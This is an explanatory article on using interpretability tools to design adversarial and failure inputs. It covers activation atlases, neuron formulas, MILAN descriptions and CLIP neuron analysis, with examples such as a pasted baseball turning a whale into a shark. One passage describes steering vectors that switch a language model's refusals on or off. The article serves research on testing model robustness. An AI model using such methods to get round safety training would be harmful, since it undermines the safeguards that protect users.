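# Finding adversarial and failure inputs by inspecting a model's internals

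## Adversarial inputs, and how looking inside a model can suggest them

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-studied cases come from image recognition, where a small change to a photograph of a bee can make a classifier report a fly, though a person would still see a bee. Researchers have published methods for making such inputs since 2013, and these methods still work. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that adversarial examples can be generated reliably but are still poorly understood. *T-VSS* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

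Most of these methods are automatic searches in which a program keeps changing an input until the model's answer changes. In a smaller line of work, a researcher examines what the network computes on the way to its answer, guesses what it has learned wrongly, and builds an input to exploit the mistake. Researchers working this way made a classifier mistake a whale for a shark by pasting a baseball into the photograph, and made another model misidentify an apple by adding a handwritten "iPod" label.

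### From pixels to class scores

A neural network that classifies images receives a colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high as a list of 150,528 numbers, one for the brightness of each of three colours at each pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total (a common one turns negative totals into zero). The result is the neuron's activation for that picture. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final answers are mostly right.

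The last layer has one output per class, so a network trained on the usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a thousand outputs. These raw scores, called logits, measure the evidence for each class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. With only two classes, scores of 2 for "bee" and 0 for "fly" would become 88% and 12%. The probability of "fly" can therefore rise because there is more evidence for a fly or less evidence for a bee.

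The layers in between are harder to read. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how one classifier, GoogLeNet, detects edges first, then textures, patterns and parts of objects. Each of these properties of the input is a feature if the network represents it in a neuron or a combination of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that raising or suppressing the feature inside the network should change the model's behaviour in the matching way. Under this definition, it is not enough for a neuron to be active whenever a dog is in the picture.

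One way to learn what a neuron responds to is to look up the photographs that activate it most. Another is feature visualisation, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) worked out in detail. Their program starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces more noise, which activates the neuron but means nothing to a person. The program therefore has to penalise fine-grained patterns, or shift and rotate the image slightly at every step so that only shapes that still activate the neuron after being moved remain.

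The resulting pictures can be misleading. One GoogLeNet neuron produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues generated several different images that activated it, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. A photograph of a spoon with roughly the right colour and texture also activated it. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Because there are many of them, later researchers have often looked for features in combinations of neurons.

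### Gradient attacks and black-box search

Feature visualisation and the standard gradient attack on a classifier use nearly the same method. Both change an input by following a gradient, which lists, for each number in the input, how much a value computed by the network would change if that number rose slightly. Feature visualisation uses the gradient of a neuron's activation, while the attack uses the gradient of the score for a wrong answer.

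Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every input number by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Take a toy classifier with three pixels. It multiplies their brightnesses by the weights 2, −3 and 1, adds up the results, and answers "fly" if the total is above zero and "bee" if it is below. Pixels of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 give a total of −1.0, a bee. In a weighted sum the gradient is just the list of weights, so with ε = 0.01 the attack raises the first and third pixels and lowers the second:

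2 × 0.21 − 3 × 0.59 + 1 × 0.41 = −0.94

The total has moved by 0.06, and the answer is still "bee". But the shift equals ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, and a real picture has 150,528 inputs. Even if every weight had a size of only 0.01, changing each pixel by the same one per cent of its range would move the total by about 15 and change the answer to "fly". Random changes of that size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.04.

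Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like simple weighted sums for the attack to work. On a one-layer model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, where the arithmetic is exact, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε at a quarter of the brightness range. The attacks commonly used today take many small steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates the gradient after each step and pulls the picture back whenever its distance from the original exceeds a fixed limit.

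A gradient attack requires access to a model's weights but no understanding of them. Black-box search works without the weights. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) changed randomly placed squares of a picture and used only the model's output scores to guide the search. Their method could outperform gradient attacks on standard benchmarks, so lacking access to the internals is not always a handicap. Ordinary testing is also black-box search, whether it means running a set of labelled photographs or having people and programs write trick questions for a language model. Barez and colleagues rate such tests as fast, cheap and essential in practice. The tests can prove that a failure exists, but not that none remain.

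### Patches, pasted objects and noise

Early attacks changed images too little for people to notice. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped this restriction and replaced part of the image. They optimised a small image, the patch, to raise the average log-probability of a chosen class when the patch was pasted into random photographs at random positions, sizes and angles. Because the background kept changing, the patch could not depend on it. Their best-known patch targeted the class "toaster". The classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed patch was placed on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

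For each patch size, Brown and colleagues then pasted the patch into 400 test photographs and, as a control, did the same with a picture of a real toaster. The classifier labeled the photographs "toaster" far less often with the real toaster than with the patch. They believe the patch works because a classifier must give one label to a scene with several objects, and so learns to label the most conspicuous one. If so, the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real toaster.

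This type of patch is easy to see but hard to describe. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, made one to get a classifier to mistake bees for flies, and it consisted of fine-grained patterns with no coherent objects. Someone who studies it learns little except that the attack works. They then made patches with an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures, and these showed coloured circles. A person can describe this attack as adding coloured balls to a bee to make the classifier see a fly. So they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, and the classifier went from 55% confidence in a bee to 97% confidence in a fly.

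In a copy/paste attack, pasting one natural image into another makes the model give an unexpected answer. The attack also tests the description about coloured balls. An optimised patch full of coloured circles might work because of a hidden pattern that a person overlooks, as Casper and colleagues point out. The traffic light was not optimised, so it is unlikely to contain such a pattern. If it works too, the circles probably contributed, and the description can be used to predict further failures. If several such objects fail to change the model's answer, the description was wrong.

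Attacks that look like noise can still be informative. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such attacks can exploit patterns that do predict the class in the training data, though the patterns are brittle and people cannot make sense of them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a second group, "adversarial bugs", which use no such patterns and are blind spots of one particular set of weights.

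Stevinson and colleagues offer a further explanation based on the network's internals. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs the others. In small artificial networks, they used this overlap to calculate which perturbation should do the most harm, then compared it with the one PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with zero for random perturbations. Such findings explain a good deal about why networks are fragile, but they don't identify which real scenes a particular classifier will get wrong, whereas an attack that can be described in words sometimes does.

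### Starting from the internals

The third way to a failing input has four steps: inspect the internals, state a hypothesis, build an input that the hypothesis predicts will fail, and test it. Take the GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Discovering that mixture is the inspection. A hypothesis might be that the network counts a car body as evidence for a fox. To build the input, a researcher could paste a car's bonnet into photographs of dogs and predict that "fox" will overtake the breed of dog. The test is to run the classifier on those photographs, and again with some other object in the bonnet's place. (The neuron is real; the experiment is invented.)

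The prediction could easily fail, because later layers combine this neuron with many others and may cancel out the car's effect. Without the last two steps, we would have a plausible explanation of the neuron but wouldn't know whether it matters to the model's answer.

Steering also relies on knowledge of the internals and is easy to confuse with this kind of attack, but it changes the model's computation rather than its input. To steer a language model, a researcher keeps the prompt the same and adds a chosen list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs. One such vector can switch a model's refusals on or off. Many papers have taken this as a sign that safety training is brittle, but the researcher has not found an input that makes the unaltered model fail.

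Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether such an input must exist. Prompts are strings of words from a finite vocabulary, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Shifting one of those points by a steering vector almost surely gives activations that no prompt can produce. They prove this under mild assumptions, both for random vectors and for the kind that researchers usually extract from contrasting sets of prompts. Even a vector chosen to match another prompt's activations at one word almost surely fails to match them at the next. In experiments on three language models, neither an algorithm that recovers prompts from activations nor long prompts full of examples came close to reproducing the steered activations.

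The theorem concerns only exact matches, so it does not rule out a prompt that produces the same harmful sentence from a different internal state. Steering can therefore suggest where a model might be weak, but someone still has to write the prompt and try it.

### Five questions for every case

Published cases differ so much in method and care that a striking picture is weak evidence by itself. Asking the same five questions about each case makes them comparable.

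1. What did the researchers inspect? It may have been one neuron, a combination of neurons, or only a patch that a gradient search had produced, and the last of these involves much less reading of the network than the first.

2. Did anyone know of the failure beforehand? Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, observe that interpretability tools have uncovered comparatively few bugs that were not already known. Rediscovering a fault that researchers planted shows that a tool can work, which is a weaker result than finding a new one.

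3. On how many inputs did they test it? A single photograph may have been close to a wrong answer already. Brown and colleagues used 400 for every size of patch.

4. Against what control? Anything pasted into a photograph covers part of it and may change the answer. When Casper and colleagues in 2021 used ordinary pictures of the target class as patches, the classifier's average confidence in that class was 0.0024, so their optimised patches had a very low baseline to beat.

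5. Could a cheaper search have found it? A test set can only expose failures whose causes appear in it, which is the main argument for looking inside. But where suitable photographs are already to hand, Casper and colleagues concede in the 2023 paper, checking by hand how the network treats them may do as well as an interpretability tool or better. A gradient attack or a few hundred guesses might also have reached the same failure.

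## The activation atlas: a baseball that turns a whale into a shark

The whale and baseball experiment comes from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), which aims to give an overview of what GoogLeNet, which they call InceptionV1, had learned to recognise. They argue that visualising its neurons one by one would not provide this, because a network rarely uses a neuron in isolation. They compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which reveal less about what English can express than common words do. Neurons can combine in far more ways than anyone could draw, so Carter and colleagues drew only combinations that occur when the network processes real photographs.

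### Making the atlas

GoogLeNet applies the same neurons to every overlapping patch of a picture, so each layer produces a list of activations, called an activation vector, for each position. A vector may contain 512 numbers. Carter and colleagues ran a million ImageNet training photographs through the network and kept one vector from each, taken at a random position away from the edges.

They then used UMAP, which arranges high-dimensional data on a flat map, to place similar vectors near one another. They laid a grid over the map, averaged the vectors within each cell, and used feature visualisation to generate a small picture, or icon, for each average. These icons make up the atlas.

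The usual way to visualise a combination of neurons is to maximise the dot product h · v, where v is the target vector and h is the vector that the picture produces. (The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) A picture can score well on this measure by activating many neurons strongly, even in the wrong pattern. Carter and colleagues found it helpful to multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity, which gives more weight to the pattern:

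score = (h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

In a layer with two neurons, a target of (1, 0) means that only the first should be active. A picture that activates both neurons at 4 has a dot product of 4 with the target. A picture with activations of (3, 0) matches the pattern exactly but has a dot product of only 3. With n = 2, the first picture's score drops to 2 and the second's stays at 3.

In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads fill the top left corner. The icons below them show fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which changes to beaches and open water. Lettering, people and fruit have their own regions. This layer has separate icons for sand and water, both of which support the class "sandbar", and a later layer combines them into one icon.

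### Comparing two classes

To find out how the network uses these activations, Carter and colleagues estimated how much each vector contributes to each class score. They call this quantity attribution:

attribution to class c = h · ∇ₕ logit(c)

The formula multiplies each neuron's activation by the rate at which the score of class c changes with that activation, and adds up the products. Suppose three neurons have activations of 3, 1 and 0, and the rates for "great white shark" are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.9. The attribution to the shark is then 1.5 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.3. If the rates for "grey whale" are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the attribution to the whale is 0.3 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.9. This activation vector supports both animals, but the attribution to the shark is 0.4 higher.

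The class scores are weighted sums of the activations in the layer just before them, so each activation's contribution is easy to calculate there. In earlier layers, how much a score changes with an activation depends on the rest of the picture, so the formula only approximates the contribution. Carter and colleagues average the attributions within each grid cell, and they warn that in early layers the results are so small that the top classes are fairly arbitrary.

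Looking at one class at a time can also mislead. Icons showing windows strongly support "fireboat", but they support "streetcar" even more. The surroundings distinguish the two classes better, since fireboats appear on water and streetcars among buildings. Carter and colleagues made a combined diagram for pairs of similar classes. An icon's horizontal position depends on the difference between its two attributions, so icons near the middle support both classes about equally and those at the edges strongly favour one. Similar icons sit close together vertically.

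### A locomotive, a baseball and some noodles

Carter and colleagues compared the classes "snorkel" and "scuba diver". On the snorkel side they saw clear tubes and bird-like creatures, and on the scuba side shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic. The metallic icon had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive", and they concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise a diver's air tanks. Adding part of a steam locomotive to a photograph of a snorkeller changed the network's classification to "scuba diver".

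The comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark" contained an icon that resembled the red stitching on a baseball. Carter and colleagues believe the detector behind it also responds to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. The icon appeared in the last layer's atlas for "great white shark" too, although its strongest attributions were to balls, with "baseball" highest. The researchers would have missed it if they had kept only the activations that support the shark more than any other class. Carter (2019), in a Google blog post, describes the detector as a shortcut that fails to distinguish the stitching from the shark's open mouth.

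Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the model's top answer to "great white shark". Pasting in a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". This fits the hypothesis. A small ball presumably adds some evidence of teeth to a scene that already contains the sea and a large grey animal, while a large one also adds plenty of evidence for a baseball.

Food stood out as a difference between "frying pan" and "wok". Icons resembling noodles, with a strong attribution to "carbonara", were on the wok side of the diagram. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the "frying pan" score, but by less than the other pasted objects had lowered the scores for their images' original classes. Carter and colleagues point out that a weaker effect was to be expected because the noodle icons were closer to the middle of the diagram.

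"Activation Atlas" calls detectors "multi-use" when they respond to very different things that look alike, as the locomotive detector and the baseball detector do. One GoogLeNet neuron similarly responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, but the atlas can also show such mixtures when they involve many neurons.

The noodles, by contrast, probably worked because the training photographs contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles, as Carter and colleagues suspect. In OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, their co-authors Olah and Schubert find this case particularly interesting because noodles are correlated with woks but do not make a pan a wok. They compare it to errors that make models unfair or biased.

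The errors caused by noodles are also easier to find through ordinary testing than those caused by a baseball. A large collection of kitchen photographs will include some frying pans full of noodles, so a tester could notice the errors without looking inside the network, but hardly any collection will include a whale next to a baseball.

### Ten patches on a thousand photographs

Carter and colleagues then assembled ten patches for each attack, including the original, and tested them on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the network's answer to the target class for about two in five images. When they used the best of the four corners and the most effective size, the success rate rose to about one in two.

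Success rates varied widely around these averages. OpenAI reports 45% for noodles and says some attacks on shared detectors succeeded up to 93% of the time. Other patches must have done much worse to bring the average down to one in two.

The paired classes are so similar that hiding part of a whale might alone leave "great white shark" as the model's next-best answer. As a control, Carter and colleagues used a patch of random noise, which hides part of the whale without adding anything that looks like teeth.

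Noise is still a weak substitute for a real object. A clock or a tennis ball would have been a stricter control, since it would show whether any conspicuous object has the same effect. The choice of corner and size also gives each patch several attempts at every photograph, so the noise patch would need the same number of attempts for a fair comparison with the one-in-two figure.

### What the atlas contributed

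Carter and colleagues write that adversarial patches, the optimised images described earlier, are far more effective and much more reliable than these attacks. Not every pair of classes led them to a working patch, many icons had little or no effect when they tried to exploit them, and they tested only one network. They say a different approach would probably be better for finding patches like theirs systematically, but point out that the atlas revealed such patches before they knew to look for them. Casper and colleagues later reproduced these attacks automatically.

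That claim about discovery is reasonable, but someone could also have found the baseball without an atlas. Steam locomotives, baseballs and carbonara are all ImageNet classes, so a program could have pasted one example of each of the thousand classes into 50 photographs of every class and recorded the network's predictions. That would take 50 million runs, compared with the million photographs used to build the atlas, but would require no understanding of the network's internals. However, somebody would first have had to suspect that pasting in unrelated objects was worth trying. The resulting list of errors would also lack an explanation, such as the resemblance between stitching and teeth, that could suggest further objects to test.

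The atlas is limited as a tool for finding adversarial inputs because it contains only activations from the photographs used to build it and does not show how those activations might combine in new ways. No icon represents a whale with a baseball, so Carter and colleagues had to notice an out-of-place object on the shark side and think of adding it to a picture of a whale.

The map also depends on several arbitrary choices. A different program for arranging the vectors can change the layout, and a badly chosen grid can hide a feature by averaging it with its neighbours. Atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare, so anyone checking a new version of a model has to start again.

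### Whether the icons can be trusted

All of these hypotheses began with a person deciding that a computer-generated picture resembled a baseball or a bowl of noodles. If feature visualisation misrepresents what a network responds to, the method is unreliable. Several groups have since tested whether the visualisations are misleading, mostly on GoogLeNet itself.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people pictures that strongly activated one part of the network and asked them which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time when the pictures were feature visualisations and 92% when they were ordinary photographs from the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered faster and more confidently with the dataset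 photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. The task was about as easy as it could be, since the two photographs to choose from came from opposite extremes of activation.

A later experiment tested something closer to an attacker's task, which is to predict how changing a picture will change the network's response. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different area. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. They were right about 67% of the time with feature visualisations, 66% to 67% with other reference pictures, such as dataset photographs, and 60% with no reference pictures. The simple rule of always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible would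 have scored 63%.

GoogLeNet is also a favourable case, because researchers developed and tuned feature visualisation largely on this network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Dataset photographs again helped more than visualisations, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. An atlas of a more accurate classifier might therefore be harder to read.

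Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether GoogLeNet processes the visualisation of a class in the same way as photographs of that class. They compared the activations in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where a generated "cat" was no more similar to photographs of cats than to photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. It rose only in the last third.

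Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for caution. Feature visualisation looks for the input that activates a neuron most, but you can infer very little about a function's values elsewhere from its peak. Suppose two neurons respond most strongly to the same picture of a baseball, but one responds almost as strongly to a shark's mouth while the other does not respond to it at all. Their visualisations would be identical, but only the first neuron could cause the network to mistake the whale for a shark. The researchers prove that, without strong assumptions about the network, even someone who has both the most and least activating pictures cannot be guaranteed to predict correctly whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. They also altered networks so that the visualisations showed arbitrary images, such as the Mona Lisa, while the networks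 classified photographs almost exactly as before.

Newer methods produce clearer pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a picture until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real photographs, instead of maximising the activation. For the network ResNet50, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, identified the correct class for 67% of VITAL's pictures, 7% of those from the older standard method and 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, people also described VITAL's pictures more accurately.

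Clearer pictures may be less useful for finding failures. A method that pulls its pictures towards real photographs of sharks might remove a baseball from them, because sharks and baseballs do not appear together. It can still reveal correlations between things that do appear together, as in the noodle example. When Görgün and colleagues visualised the neurons most relevant to "pineapple", they found detectors for groups of fruit, and many of the training photographs of pineapples show several fruits together.

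Researchers still use feature visualisation, with some of these lessons in mind. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies it to image generators. To get around polysemantic neurons, it visualises features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain region that responds to faces, the picture with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the paper recommends comparing the results of several runs by eye.

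Most of this criticism does not apply to the copy/paste attacks. The network's classification of an image with a pasted baseball does not depend on how anyone interpreted an icon, and a misread icon would probably have led to a patch that failed. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using feature visualisation this way, to explore possibilities, and using other methods to confirm them. The atlas's attributions do not depend on the quality of the icons either, because they come from real photographs.

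Poor icons still lead people to waste attempts on objects that do not work, and they can hide failures that a clearer picture would have exposed. In 2021, for example, Casper and colleagues found no evidence that feature visualisation could suggest objects that would make the network confuse Indian with African elephants, which share many features.

A successful patch also confirms only part of the explanation. The experiment shows that adding a baseball can change the network's label from whale to shark, but the network might be responding to the ball's white surface or round outline rather than to the stitching. Pasting in a plain white ball, and then a strip of red stitching without the ball, would help to separate these possibilities. Dataset photographs offer another check, and people in the experiments found them easier to interpret than generated pictures. If the same detector responds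 to both baseballs and open-mouthed sharks, the photographs that activate it most strongly should include both.

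## Written descriptions of neurons used to design failures

To design a failure from the activation atlas, someone had to notice that an icon looked like a baseball. A year later, Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated this step with a program that describes each neuron with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A person can then use the formula to choose what to paste into a picture to try to change the network's answer.

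### Matching a neuron to a formula

The method needs pictures whose contents people have already outlined and named. Mu and Andreas used a collection with 1,105 labelled concepts, including objects, parts of objects, colours and whole scenes. They described the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places such as corridors and swimming holes.

For each neuron, the program records the activation at every position in every picture. It stretches this coarse map to the size of the picture and marks the pixels where the activation is in the neuron's top 0.5%. It then compares the marked pixels with the pixels that fit a formula, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

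IoU = pixels in both sets ÷ pixels in at least one set

In an invented example, a neuron fires on 100 pixels. People have labelled 200 pixels "water", and the neuron fires on 60 of them. The two sets together cover 100 + 200 − 60 = 240 pixels, so "water" scores 60/240 = 0.25. Another 60 pixels are labelled "river", and the neuron fires on 20 of them. "Water OR river" covers 260 pixels, and the neuron fires on 80 of them, so the score is 80/280 = 0.29. If 150 of the 260 pixels are blue and the neuron fires on only 5 of those, adding "AND NOT blue" leaves 110 pixels, and the neuron fires on 75 of them. The score rises to 75/135 = 0.56.

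There are far too many formulas to try all of them, so the program starts with single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then extends each with one more concept and again keeps the ten best. Mu and Andreas stopped at formulas of ten concepts because longer ones brought little improvement.

Real scores were much lower than in the invented example, averaging 0.059 with one concept per neuron and 0.099 with up to ten. Longer formulas could still correct a misleading label. One neuron's best single concept was "bullring", but its ten-concept formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields. The longer formula raised the score from 0.05 to 0.17. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

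### An igloo in a corridor

Mu and Andreas described the neurons in the last layer before the class scores, where the weight connecting a neuron to a class shows how much the neuron raises or lowers that class's score. For a given class, they listed the neurons with the largest weights and looked in their formulas for concepts that did not belong with the class.

One neuron with a large weight for "clean room" also detected ice and igloos. When researchers pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". A neuron that supported "swimming hole" fired for water that was not blue, so they coloured the water in a swimming hole blue, and the answer became "grotto".

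Mu and Andreas tried the altered pictures on three other networks trained on the same photographs: AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. The blue water also produced "grotto" in many of the models, which suggests that the training photographs themselves link the colour of water to the type of place. The igloo did not work consistently across the networks, and they concluded that this error was specific to ResNet-18. The first error could have been found by testing any of these networks or counting colours in the training set, so the igloo is better evidence for looking inside a particular network.

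An appendix reports tests that varied the size and position of the pasted object in three of the attacks. If the object was too small, the model usually still gave its original answer. Otherwise, the igloo worked quite reliably, while a cradle pasted into a street to produce "fire escape" worked less reliably. Washing machines on a forest path were supposed to produce "viaduct" but sometimes produced "aqueduct".

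The cradle example also shows how a poor description can lead to a working attack. The program had matched a neuron to "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and Mu and Andreas recognised that all three have vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. If the neuron responds to vertical rails, a radiator or a row of railings should work as well as a cradle, but they did not report trying either.

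### Nobody but the ladies

Mu and Andreas used the same method on natural language inference. In this task, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). The concepts here were facts about the sentences, such as whether the hypothesis contains a particular word or how many words the two sentences share. A neuron counted as firing when its activation was above zero.

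One neuron fired mainly when the hypothesis contained "nobody". Its weights were −0.117 for entailment, −0.053 for neutral and +0.047 for contradiction, so an activation of 10 would raise the contradiction score by 1.64 relative to entailment. Mu and Andreas took the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking", which the model correctly classified as entailment. They changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The correct answer is now neutral, since other people might be cooking too, but the model answered contradiction.

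Another neuron responded to "couch" and other indoor words. Adding "near a couch" to a hypothesis about women sitting around a table again changed the model's answer from entailment to contradiction, although the premise did not rule out a couch. In two other examples, the edit changed the correct answer, but the model did not change its prediction. For instance, it still predicted that people sitting "in a pool" must be inside.

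Scene-classifier neurons with higher IoU scores tended to be active when the network was right (a correlation of 0.31), but in the language model the correlation was −0.60. Mu and Andreas argue that a neuron which a few words can summarise is probably relying on a shortcut, because the language task requires more than spotting words. If so, the neurons that are easiest to describe would be the best place to start looking for failures.

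These shortcuts were partly known already. Earlier researchers had counted words in the training data and found that "sleeping" and "nobody" were the two most strongly associated with contradiction. Anyone with that list could have written the sentence about the ladies without examining any neurons. Examining the neurons added evidence that the model had learned the association, and provided weights that could be used to predict which way the answer would move.

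### Descriptions in ordinary language

A formula can only contain concepts that somebody has labelled. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed this limit with MILAN, a system that writes a short phrase for each neuron. For each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, they first collected the 15 pictures that activated it most and highlighted the regions where it fired. Three people per neuron then described what the regions had in common.

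Hernandez and colleagues trained one model on these answers to estimate how likely a person would be to write description d for a set of regions E. A second model estimated how common the description was overall. MILAN generates 50 candidates and picks the one with the highest score:

score = log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term penalises phrases that would fit almost any neuron. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that "animals" has a probability of 0.10 given the regions and 0.05 overall, while "dog faces" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.002. "Animals" scores −1.70 and "dog faces" −1.28, so MILAN chooses the more specific phrase even though people would write it slightly less often for these regions.

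To look for failures, Hernandez and colleagues chose neurons whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, one neuron's description mentioned animals and vehicles, and the neuron had large weights for the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". They chose three ImageNet photographs that contained neither animals nor vehicles and pasted an object from another photograph into each. They report that this led the network to predict classes unrelated to the pasted object, such as "amphibian" when the object was a military vehicle.

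That example is weaker than it looks. In ImageNet, the class label "amphibian" is short for "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", and frogs and newts have their own classes. The network confused one kind of vehicle with another, which is a fairly ordinary mistake and not evidence that it mixed up vehicles with animals.

MILAN did better in an experiment with a proper comparison. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten classes, with the correct class name written in a corner of half the pictures. Its accuracy was 69.9% on pictures without misleading text and 58.8% on pictures with randomly chosen class names. Deleting 13 neurons that MILAN had described with words such as "text" or "letter" raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points, while deleting neurons regardless of their descriptions raised it by less than one point. The descriptions had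 therefore identified neurons that contributed to the failure, although the researchers had planted this weakness themselves and knew what to look for.

### How much a few pictures prove

The copy/paste attacks in both papers show that a description can lead a person to an input on which the model fails, but not how often this happens. Each attack changed one photograph or one pair of sentences, and neither paper reports how many attempts failed. Mu and Andreas's test of size and position comes closest to a robustness check, but it always uses the same object. To find out whether the igloo mattered, they would have needed to paste a tent or a white van into the same corridor, then repeat the comparison on a few hundred corridors. Carter and colleagues' earlier test of atlas patches on 1,000 photographs was much stronger. Casper and colleagues later automated the search for such attacks across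 a whole network.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, ran the missing controls for a similar attack. They calculated how each neuron in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, affects the final output through later layers. Because CLIP represents pictures and text in the same space, they could express this effect as a combination of words. For one neuron, the words included both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

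To make CLIP mistake a ship for a truck, the researchers selected the 100 neurons that most affected the choice between the two and collected the words with the most weight in those neurons' descriptions. A language model wrote scenes that combined these words with a ship, and an image generator drew them. The researchers removed pictures that lacked a ship or contained a truck. They compared the results with those from two other sets of words. The first set came from random neurons. The second contained the words that CLIP's text encoder placed closest to the difference between the two classes, a method that requires no analysis of neurons.

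| True class → CLIP's answer | Words from selected neurons | Closest words, no neurons | Words from random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The figures are the number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs. The results for birds varied so much between runs that the neurons' advantage there may be chance, but the neurons clearly helped for the other pairs. Although most of the attacks failed, these results are better evidence for using neuron descriptions than the igloo example is.

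### How accurate the descriptions are

An overly broad description of a neuron suggests objects that do not activate it, so attacks using them fail, while an overly narrow one omits objects that would have worked. For example, MILAN's description of a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes, which an attacker would want to know about.

Researchers have often checked descriptions by showing people the pictures that activate a neuron most and asking whether the description fits. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) explain that this check can miss descriptions that are too broad. If a neuron fires for dogs and cats but for no other animal, "animals" fits every picture that activates it and gets the same perfect score as "pets". IoU would penalise "animals" because bears and flamingos leave the neuron inactive. Of the 18 measures they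 tested, only five, including IoU and correlation, reliably detected descriptions that were too broad or too narrow.

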